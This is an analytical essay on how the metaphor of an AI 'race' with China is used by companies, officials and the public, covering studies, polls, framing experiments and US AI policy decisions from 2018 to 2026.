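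Some apparently cultural attitudes also have an economic history. Surveys and news reports often describe Chinese people as enthusiastic about AI, although youth unemployment is close to 17 percent and many expect AI to take more jobs. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces this attitude to the upheavals of the 1990s, when tens of millions of workers at state companies lost their jobs. People learned then that change would come whatever they thought of it, and that the only acceptable response was to get on board.

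## Who uses which metaphors, and whether they change opinions

Speeches, posts and articles show which metaphors people use for AI progress, but not how common each one is or whether it persuades anybody. To find that out, researchers have counted metaphors, polled the public and run a few experiments.

### Who talks about a race

Daniel Stone, a Cambridge researcher, studied how people talk about AI in the European Union, Britain and the United States. His sample of about 300,000 words includes speeches by political leaders and many committee hearings, where companies, officials and campaigners address the same legislators. To represent the public, he used social media comments on those proceedings. Stone groups metaphors that borrow from the same source, such as war or a journey, into "narrative frames". The table shows which frames each group favoured, according to his *International AI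 Narratives Research* (2024).

| Speakers | Most common frames |
|---|---|
| Presidents, prime ministers and other leaders | Building, journey, war |
| Legislators | War, journey, machine |
| Civil servants | Journey |
| Technology companies | Race, often with substance or car |
| Advocates and academics | War, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| The public | War, myth, machine, transaction |

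Stone argues that the race metaphor suits companies because it has a prize that everyone wants and a champion who runs on the public's behalf. It allows only for rules that keep the race fair, not for debate about whether to hold it. Civil servants prefer the vaguer metaphor of a journey. A police intelligence director, for example, told British legislators that "we're on a journey at the moment" without saying where it led. Stone thinks the two groups sound to legislators as if they agree, although only the companies have named a destination.

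He ranks the frames without giving counts, so the race could make up 30 percent of companies' metaphors or 90 percent. The sample is also small once divided among the groups. If seven groups of speakers in three places had equal shares, each would have about 14,000 words, or an hour and a half of speech, so a few talkative witnesses could determine a group's favourite metaphor.

Stone infers from the companies' consistency that they choose the race metaphor deliberately. They may, but AI companies also do compete with one another, and people in the same business tend to talk alike. Nor can we tell what someone wants from the metaphor they use. In one of Stone's examples, Dario Amodei used the race metaphor to ask for rules, telling a congressional committee that as companies "race to be the first", they should face regular testing and audits.

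The pattern may have changed since Stone's talk in August 2024. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out an advertisement about winning the "AI War".

Stone's boldest claim is that advocates who use war metaphors end up helping the companies. In his account, talk of war makes people look for an enemy. Advocates don't agree on who the enemy is, and most people don't think technology executives are evil enough to be it, so the public settles on a foreign state. The companies' request for support against foreign rivals then sounds reasonable. This is a plausible guess about how listeners think, but it can't be tested with a collection of speeches and comments.

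### From 685 metaphors to 49 frames

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, explains the coding scheme. He started with MetaNet, a database that grew out of Lakoff and Johnson's work and lists 685 metaphors in the form "ARGUMENT is WAR". He split each metaphor at the "is" and grouped the second halves by theme. WAR, BATTLEFIELD and INVADING A TERRITORY, for example, all went into a single WAR frame. (Stone calls the second half the target, but in Lakoff and Johnson's terms it is the source.)

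He then compared his groups with 82 studies of political language. Frames that were much the same often had different names in these studies, such as "conflict", "battle" and "war", so he merged them. He added subtypes where one frame covered several kinds of story. For example, JOURNEY includes RACE, which is about speed and rivals, and QUEST, which is about hardship and purpose. This gave him 49 frames in all, made up of 22 main frames and 27 subtypes.

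A shared list of metaphor categories makes studies easier to compare, because otherwise each researcher invents new ones, but someone still has to decide where each phrase belongs. Stone treats "arms race" as a blend of WAR and RACE, so two researchers could count it differently and reach different conclusions about which metaphor dominates. He also lists "Deploying AI Safety" under WAR, although engineers routinely use "deploy" for software without intending a military meaning.

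Stone acknowledges that the scheme still needs a test of *inter-coder reliability*, meaning how often two people working separately put the same passage in the same category. Without one, it is hard to know how much the ranking in his talk reflects the coder's judgment rather than the speakers. He also drew only on studies in English, so the scheme may not work as well for other languages.

### Newspapers and the public's own metaphors

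Nguyen's *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in The Guardian Newspaper* identifies five metaphors for AI development in 33 articles: a war, a race, a conversation, a dance and a game. These account for about 40 expressions, compared with more than 100 that describe AI itself as a human being, an animal or a natural force. Maas's list of analogies also contains more for AI itself than for its development. But 33 articles from one British newspaper are too few to show how the press as a whole writes about AI.

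For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts by topic, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three main debates: how developers make AI, what kind of thing it is, and how people should use it. The third includes whether to speed up or slow down AI development. Sorting by topic can show that people argue about speed, but not how often they call AI development a race. The researchers use a metaphor themselves when they ask how people can make sense of AI's "rapid takeoff".

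Neither study compares the American and Chinese press. Liu and Widder compare texts from the two countries, but only texts about DeepSeek, so their work doesn't show how often each country's newspapers describe AI as a race in their overall coverage.

Ordinary Americans rarely mention a race when they describe AI in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked almost 13,000 people between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". The most common answers were a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). None of the 20 main types of answer was a race or a war. The closest answers to a metaphor for progress were a force that will shape the future (5 percent) and an unexplored realm such as an ocean or a jungle (2 percent). However, the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works,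 and "a race" would be an odd answer.

People's metaphors were related to their trust in AI. Factors such as age, gender and use of AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding people's metaphors, and how warm, competent and human those metaphors made AI sound, raised this to 21 percent. But this doesn't show that metaphors affect trust, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to describe it with a metaphor such as "thief".

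### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether different messages change opinions about AI in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of Oxford University. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A quarter of the people read nothing else. Each of the others read one of three messages:

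- The nationalist message called for more government investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by an American security official about "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risks message warned that the two countries might rush to use military AI they didn't understand, causing catastrophic accidents. It quoted Elon Musk, who thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
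- The common-humanity message gave the same warning in the same words, but quoted Stephen Hawking instead. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thought researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

People then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table shows the average answers from GovAI's *Appendix B*, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), leaving out people who said they didn't know.

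| Message | Agreed to invest | Average | Agreed to cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| War risks | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the war-risks message reduced agreement with investing more "by 27%" and that the other messages had little effect. Despite the 27% figure, the share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

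The 27 percent is probably a relative change in the average score. In the table, the average falls from 0.62 to 0.43, or by about 31 percent. Such a percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.62 to 3.43, or by about 5 percent. The effect is clearer in points: the message lowered the average by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

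Even that effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published answers suggests that chance would produce a gap this large in about one of every 60 comparisons. With three messages and two statements, there were six comparisons, so the chance of at least one such gap was nearly one in ten.

The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt, because it contained the same warning about accidents but didn't change support for investment. Perhaps the prospect of a world war changed people's minds, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning. The nationalist message didn't increase support for investment either, despite its reference to the Manhattan Project.

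The experiment also tested arguments rather than the metaphor, since all four groups read about an "AI arms race" before they answered. The results therefore don't show what people would have thought without the phrase. They still count slightly against Stone's theory about war metaphors, because the most alarming message, if it had any effect, made people less eager to arm against China.

People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, even though the statements look like opposites. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the more people favoured one, the less they favoured the other. Among people who read the war-risks message, it was −0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, so that message may have made the two policies look a little more like alternatives. Wanting both can be consistent, as when America built missiles during the Cold War while negotiating limits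 on them.

Another experiment in the survey changed only the name of the technology. Zhang and Dafoe asked some people whether AI requires careful management, others whether robots do, and others about both together. Between 81 and 84 percent of each group agreed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

### War or race?

The nearest direct comparison of "war" and "race" metaphors is about climate change. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people one of three versions of a short news article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The versions referred to a war against climate change, a race against it, or just the issue of climate change. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to The Conversation.

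Readers of the war version saw climate change as more urgent and dangerous than readers of the race version did, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. This was true whether the article emphasised near-term or long-term goals. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between.

In this experiment, the race metaphor seems to have made climate change sound slightly less pressing than plain language did, which is evidence against the idea that calling something a race always makes people feel hurried. But a race against climate change has no human opponent, whereas the opponent in the AI race is usually China. Fear of a rival might create urgency that a race against a problem doesn't.

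The effect of a war metaphor also depends on the audience. Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* describes another experiment, in which war metaphors made people more anxious about climate change, especially Republicans. But Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become willing to act. Measuring only anxiety would therefore have wrongly suggested that Republicans were easier to persuade. *War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018) concludes that "blanket statements" about whether war metaphors are useful are misguided.

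Recent experiments about AI have tested other kinds of language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design that would also work for testing the race metaphor. People answer questions about AI, read a packet of material like the news features and white papers found online, and answer the questions again. Only some packets describe AI in human terms. Before and after reading, people also write a short description of a conversation with a chatbot, which can show whether they have adopted those terms. A packet is much closer to what people normally read than the single changed word in some of the crime experiments.

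Experts may be harder to influence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. The readings contained arguments and evidence, so a single exposure to a metaphor alone would probably have even less effect.

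### Valuing the lead and choosing safety

Opinion polls can show how far the public shares the goal of winning the AI race, but they can't show the effect of the race metaphor because they don't vary it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) report the institutes' own surveys. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll by his firm, Change Research. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists. An undated survey by the polling company Public First also made people choose between two priorities.

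| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is it for America to lead the world in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important, if at all, is it for America to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
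| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Human Artistry Campaign | Americans, published March 2026 | Support for AI guardrails, copyright protection and leading China | Guardrails and copyright were more popular than leading China |
| Public First | Americans, undated | Stay at the technological frontier, or develop AI responsibly even if countries like China lead? | 43% chose the frontier, 35% responsible development |

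Much of the gap between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent may come from which answers each institute counted. RAND counted everyone above the middle of its scale. If Pew had also counted people who called leadership "somewhat" important, its figure would have been 77 percent. Only 22 percent called leadership extremely important, according to the full results published by Pew Research Center (2026).

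RAND concluded that the public seems to agree that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. The question doesn't support this, because people rated American leadership on its own, without having to choose between it and other goals. Someone could give 10 out of 10 to leading in AI, and also to safe AI, good schools and clean water.

A voter can consistently want both American leadership in AI and stricter rules. If she rated American leadership 8 out of 10 and the safety of AI 9, she would belong to the 72 percent in RAND's survey and choose stricter rules in Change Research's. In Change Research's survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

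The voter may also doubt that stricter rules would make America lose its lead. She is told to accept that they might, but people don't always accept the premises of survey questions. If she thinks careful companies would do just as well, she gives up little by choosing stricter rules, so her choice doesn't quite mean she would let China win.

In Public First's poll, more people chose "staying at the technological frontier" than "responsible development", and neither option got a majority, which is a good reason not to conclude that Americans always put safety first. Staying at the frontier may sound more attractive than resisting stricter rules, and "responsible development" is vaguer than a rule. But the two polls also had different samples and probably different dates, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered. Randomly assigning the two wordings within a single sample would show how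 much it did.

The Human Artistry Campaign's members have an obvious interest in copyright protection, though that doesn't make the poll wrong. The result is also weaker evidence about priorities than a forced choice would be, because more people can support guardrails than support beating China even if most of them would pick beating China when the two conflict.

Americans' views differ widely by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent on the Democratic side. The age gap was larger, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Change Research found that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

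People who know more about AI seem more likely to want both American leadership in AI and regulation of it. RAND found that people more familiar with AI thought American leadership was more important, though they weren't more worried about China taking the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found that support for regulation was higher among people who knew more about AI and among those who thought it was risky. It found no difference by political ideology.

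When Pew also asked which country is more advanced in AI, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said America, 18 percent said they were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Estimates of the two countries' computing power and models suggest nearly the opposite. Like the Americans who believed in the missile gap, many people think their country is behind in a contest it is probably leading. When a politician tells them that America must win the AI race, they may take this to mean that America must catch up.

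The belief dates back to at least 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. In the first group, 46 percent rated American research above average or the best in the world, while 53 percent of the second group gave Chinese research one of those ratings. Talk of a race may have encouraged this belief, but so may news about Chinese technology, and none of these polls can separate the two effects.

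### Beliefs about when

Researchers know roughly who uses which metaphors and have some weak evidence about how metaphors affect opinions on policy. They have hardly begun to measure whether metaphors affect how soon people expect human-level AI, even though "takeoff", "wall" and "winter" are mostly about timing.

GovAI (2019) reports that the median American in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave a 54 percent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Zhang and Dafoe got a 50 percent chance by 2026 when they combined the forecasts using the method from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' own date was 2061, though for a harder goal. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that many Swedes expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years. The two public surveys asked different questions seven years apart,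 so the Swedes' longer timelines can't be attributed to the stories people hear in each country.

Zhang and Dafoe's data might allow a first test of whether people who had just read about China's "Manhattan Project" expected powerful AI sooner than people who hadn't, because the arms-race messages came before the question about dates in their questionnaire. This wouldn't isolate the metaphor's effect, since everyone read about an arms race.

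A better experiment would show everybody the same figures on recent AI progress. Some people would also read that AI was taking off, others that it was approaching a wall, and the rest would see only the figures. All of them would then estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The experiment would need a large sample because people's guesses vary widely. In 2018, a quarter of Americans put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 70 percent or more. The experiment would also have to ask everyone the question in the same form, since changing the form alone can move forecasts by many years.

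## How these framings are used in lobbying and policy

Polls and experiments on framing mostly concern the general public, but lobbyists only have to persuade a few hundred legislators, a governor or the president. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Describing AI as a race with China seems to have changed American AI policy since 2018 less than one might expect. Politicians have often cited the race to support policies they already wanted, and several times they heard the argument and voted the other way. To judge whether the argument changed a decision, it helps to ask what the decision-makers wanted beforehand and what they gave up by acting on it.

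### From Facebook to the chip controls

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American officials who say the competition is real can cite this plan as evidence.

Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against regulation in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the law held American companies back in areas such as face recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which show that he planned to answer questions about breaking up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

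Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards. But it had failed to pass one for years before anyone brought up Chinese face recognition, so Zuckerberg's argument probably made little difference. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, after paying $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, wrote in its 2021 final report that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, a much smaller rise than the commission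 had asked for.

The government followed its advice on exports more closely. In October 2022 the Biden administration all but banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department said that China was using such chips to develop weapons and carry out surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

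The chip export controls are the decision in this history that the race framing most plausibly changed. They cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets, so the government wasn't simply giving the industry what it wanted. Sullivan's reason was also about relative position, since a country that only wanted good chips for itself would not need to stop others from buying them. Still, America restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and fear of a rival's army is enough to explain such a policy without the race framing.

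### How AGI became the finish line

WIRED traced the controls to a few officials who had worked together at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at Schmidt's commission. So at least some of the people behind the controls had thought about very powerful AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

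After that, according to Transformer, three ideas became popular among policymakers in Washington: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together they make a strong case for slowing China down, but the case depends on all three. If AGI were forty years away, today's chips would be obsolete long before it arrived. If it came gradually, the country behind would have time to notice and respond. And if being first brought no lasting advantage, a government could accept being second. Someone who accepts all three should think that delaying China by even a year or two justifies great sacrifices.

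The Biden administration tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, which stopped sales of Nvidia's H800. In January 2025 it announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy. That month Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they'd had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Congress's commission on China had gone further two months earlier by proposing a Manhattan Project for AGI.

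Biden's officials regulated American companies despite the AI race. An executive order in October 2023 required the developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Regulating companies is compatible with trying to stay ahead, because a country with a larger lead can spend more time on safety without losing it. Dario Amodei makes much the same argument for export controls.

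### "Let China take the lead"

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the framing of AI as a race with China to oppose SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. It paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

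The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He may also have had unstated reasons. AI companies had said that the bill would drive engineers and start-ups out of California, which would worry a governor regardless of competition with China. The campaign against the bill succeeded, but there is little sign that the argument about China was the reason.

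Donald Trump's first AI decision is a much clearer case of the race with China being used to justify a policy after the fact. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Republicans had promised in their platform six months earlier to repeal the order, so R1 can't have been the reason. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

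Three days later, Trump made it official policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and ordered a plan for achieving it. OpenAI's suggestions for the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, did so in support of every proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government, and let companies train models on copyrighted work.

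OpenAI used the government's own language to ask for things the government already mostly favoured. Copyright is a better test of the argument's power, because the administration had not committed to a position on it. The finished plan did not adopt OpenAI's copyright proposal, although Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from.

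### The vote on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. Arbel and Tokson recount that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that a lobbyist complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements carried the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

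The House passed the bill on May 22, but the vote is weak evidence of how persuasive these arguments were. The ban took up a few paragraphs of a bill more than 1,000 pages long, and most members were voting on taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

In a separate vote on July 1, senators removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Ted Cruz had said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", but even he voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost. His opponents had talked about protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states. Senators from both parties say America must stay ahead of China, but nearly all of them thought something else mattered more in this case, or at least did not want to be seen voting for the ban.

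Trump didn't give up on the idea. That December he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### "Winning the Race"

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, three weeks after the Senate vote. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It then says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

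An ecosystem means companies, customers, chips and software, so this race is for market share more than for AGI. The plan recommended removing regulations, approving data centres faster and buying more AI for the military. It also advised steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, a milder version of what the Senate had just rejected. But it treated some precautions as compatible with the race, calling for research into how AI models work, tests of leading models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

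Defense secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the military to put AI into a range of its systems. He wrote that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument depends on the race more than most of these examples do, because he admits that haste carries risks and uses the race to justify them. That judgment could be right for software that schedules repairs but badly wrong for weapons.

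The plan's first line also drew a complaint in China. Sacks of New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One conversation can't show how common the problem was, but critics of race language had predicted this kind of harm, and it fits how a security dilemma works.

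### Selling chips to the other runner

The move from AGI to market share changed what the race implied about chips. White House advisers such as David Sacks, who wanted the world to run on American technology, still called it a race, but the prize they had in mind supports the opposite policy:

| | AGI is the finish line | Worldwide adoption is the finish line |
|---|---|---|
| How America wins | It builds AGI before China does | Most of the world uses American chips and software |
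| What a chip sold to China does | Helps a rival reach AGI | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier |
| Policy on chips | Restrict sales | Allow sales |
| Supporters | Biden's officials, Anthropic | David Sacks, Nvidia |
| Cost if the view is wrong | China builds its own chip industry sooner | China gets AGI sooner, perhaps first |

Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government got a quarter of the money from those sales.

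Each side has some evidence. DeepSeek's founder has complained about the chip ban, which suggests that restrictions slow Chinese developers down. But his company relies on Nvidia's software, which is the kind of dependence Sacks hopes to preserve. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AGI is near and whether China would build its own chips anyway, and calling the competition a race doesn't help answer either question.

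One likely reason officials still talk about an AI "race" is that the word persuades people who disagree about most other things. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, is no ally of Trump's, but Arbel and Tokson quote him as fearing that if China gets ahead in AI, America will fall behind "everywhere". An official who talks about a race can get a hearing both from people who fear Chinese AGI and from people who want to sell more chips.

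### Does deregulation help anyone win?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) asks whether weaker rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether AI is really a race. Abiri, a law professor, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. This view depends on the assumptions that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer.

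Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safety rules to get ahead might have little advantage left a year later. This is a fair point about test scores, but they don't measure a country's computing power, where America's lead is larger and harder to copy.

On the second assumption, he argues that good rules can speed up innovation. Companies report that clear rules make development smoother, and environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The car example seems optimistic as a guide to AI, because a rule against exhaust fumes clearly favors cars that produce none, and it isn't clear which AI companies would benefit similarly.

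But Abiri's argument doesn't require regulation to help, only to do less harm than its opponents think, and the harm depends on the rule. If American companies are six months ahead, a law that adds two weeks of testing before each release could reduce the lead to about five and a half months. A law that makes every model wait a year for a licence would eliminate it. Anyone who argues that regulation will lose the race therefore needs to specify which kind of law they mean.

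He answers the third assumption by looking at security over three periods. In the near term, weak rules make cyberattacks and automated disinformation easier. After that, they could give small groups the means to make biological weapons, and in the long run countries could deploy AGI that nobody can control. The title refers to the way each country's deregulation gives the others a reason to deregulate too, which leaves all of them less safe.

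The first part of this argument is in tension with the last. If Chinese companies can match American models within months and publish the weights, a terrorist who can't use an American model because of American rules could soon download a Chinese one. The faster AI spreads, the less any one country's rules on models can achieve. Some of the safeguards Abiri defends avoid this problem. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check what a customer is asking for, whichever model helped design it.

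### Who pays the critics

The companies have clear interests in these debates. Nvidia sells chips, OpenAI wants data centres and training data, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that export controls hold back. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for an enormous expansion of computing power to beat China. Soon after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

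Critics of the race to AGI have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also pays for the centre where the article's writer works. It has also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that, according to the article, shaped Biden's AGI race. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic in 2025. Because a single donor has supported people who built the case for racing to AGI, people who attack it, and one of the companies in the race, knowing who paid for an argument in this debate is not much help in predicting which side it supports.

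Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen and has affiliations with Yale and Singapore Management University, recommends regulation for both China and the United States. Arbel and Tokson, who teach law in Alabama and Utah, reach similar conclusions. Both facts weigh against the suspicion an American official might have that Abiri, as an employee of a Chinese state university, wants America to slow down.

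### Three states that regulated anyway

Three American states have passed safety laws on the most advanced AI despite the framing of AI as a race with China. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

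The companies' lobbying may still have weakened the laws. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed more duties on them directly. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to fear of China and how much to ordinary complaints about cost. Illinois then added a stricter requirement than either of the other two states had, so the laws haven't steadily weakened.

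States may also be a poor place to test the race argument, because governors aren't responsible for national defense or negotiations with Beijing. Losing to China would be a problem for the whole country, while a governor has to respond directly to a scandal over a chatbot and a teenager. Congress is responsible for national security, and it has passed no comparable law. The race argument may be more persuasive there, but Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law either, so its inaction may have other causes.

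### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

Trump plainly described AI as a race at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026. *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and that America was leading China "by a lot". He also said that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that the Justice Department would monitor the technology.

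In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would use "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence. According to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026), he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The new usage undermines the sentence about winning. Winning could mean being first to build superintelligence if the word refers to AI far more capable than any human, but if it refers to any AI at all, both countries have had it for years.

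Trump also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He had turned down new guardrails at home the week before the speech.

Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new term, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, and the Chinese text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

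Some people compared the channel to the red telephone of the Cold War. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had similarly asked the leading AI powers that week to talk as America and the Soviet Union once had (The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026)). Language borrowed from a conflict can evidently support cooperation as well as escalation. Xi himself said that the countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", in the words of People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

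The race framing may have limited what these talks covered, though it didn't prevent them. At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government promised to limit its models, and Berkowitz notes that it's unclear which incidents would call for a warning.

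In September Scott Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. In November he told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though he still described them as competitors. A warning about an escaped AI system protects the country that receives it and barely reduces the sender's lead, which may be why the two governments could agree on that much.
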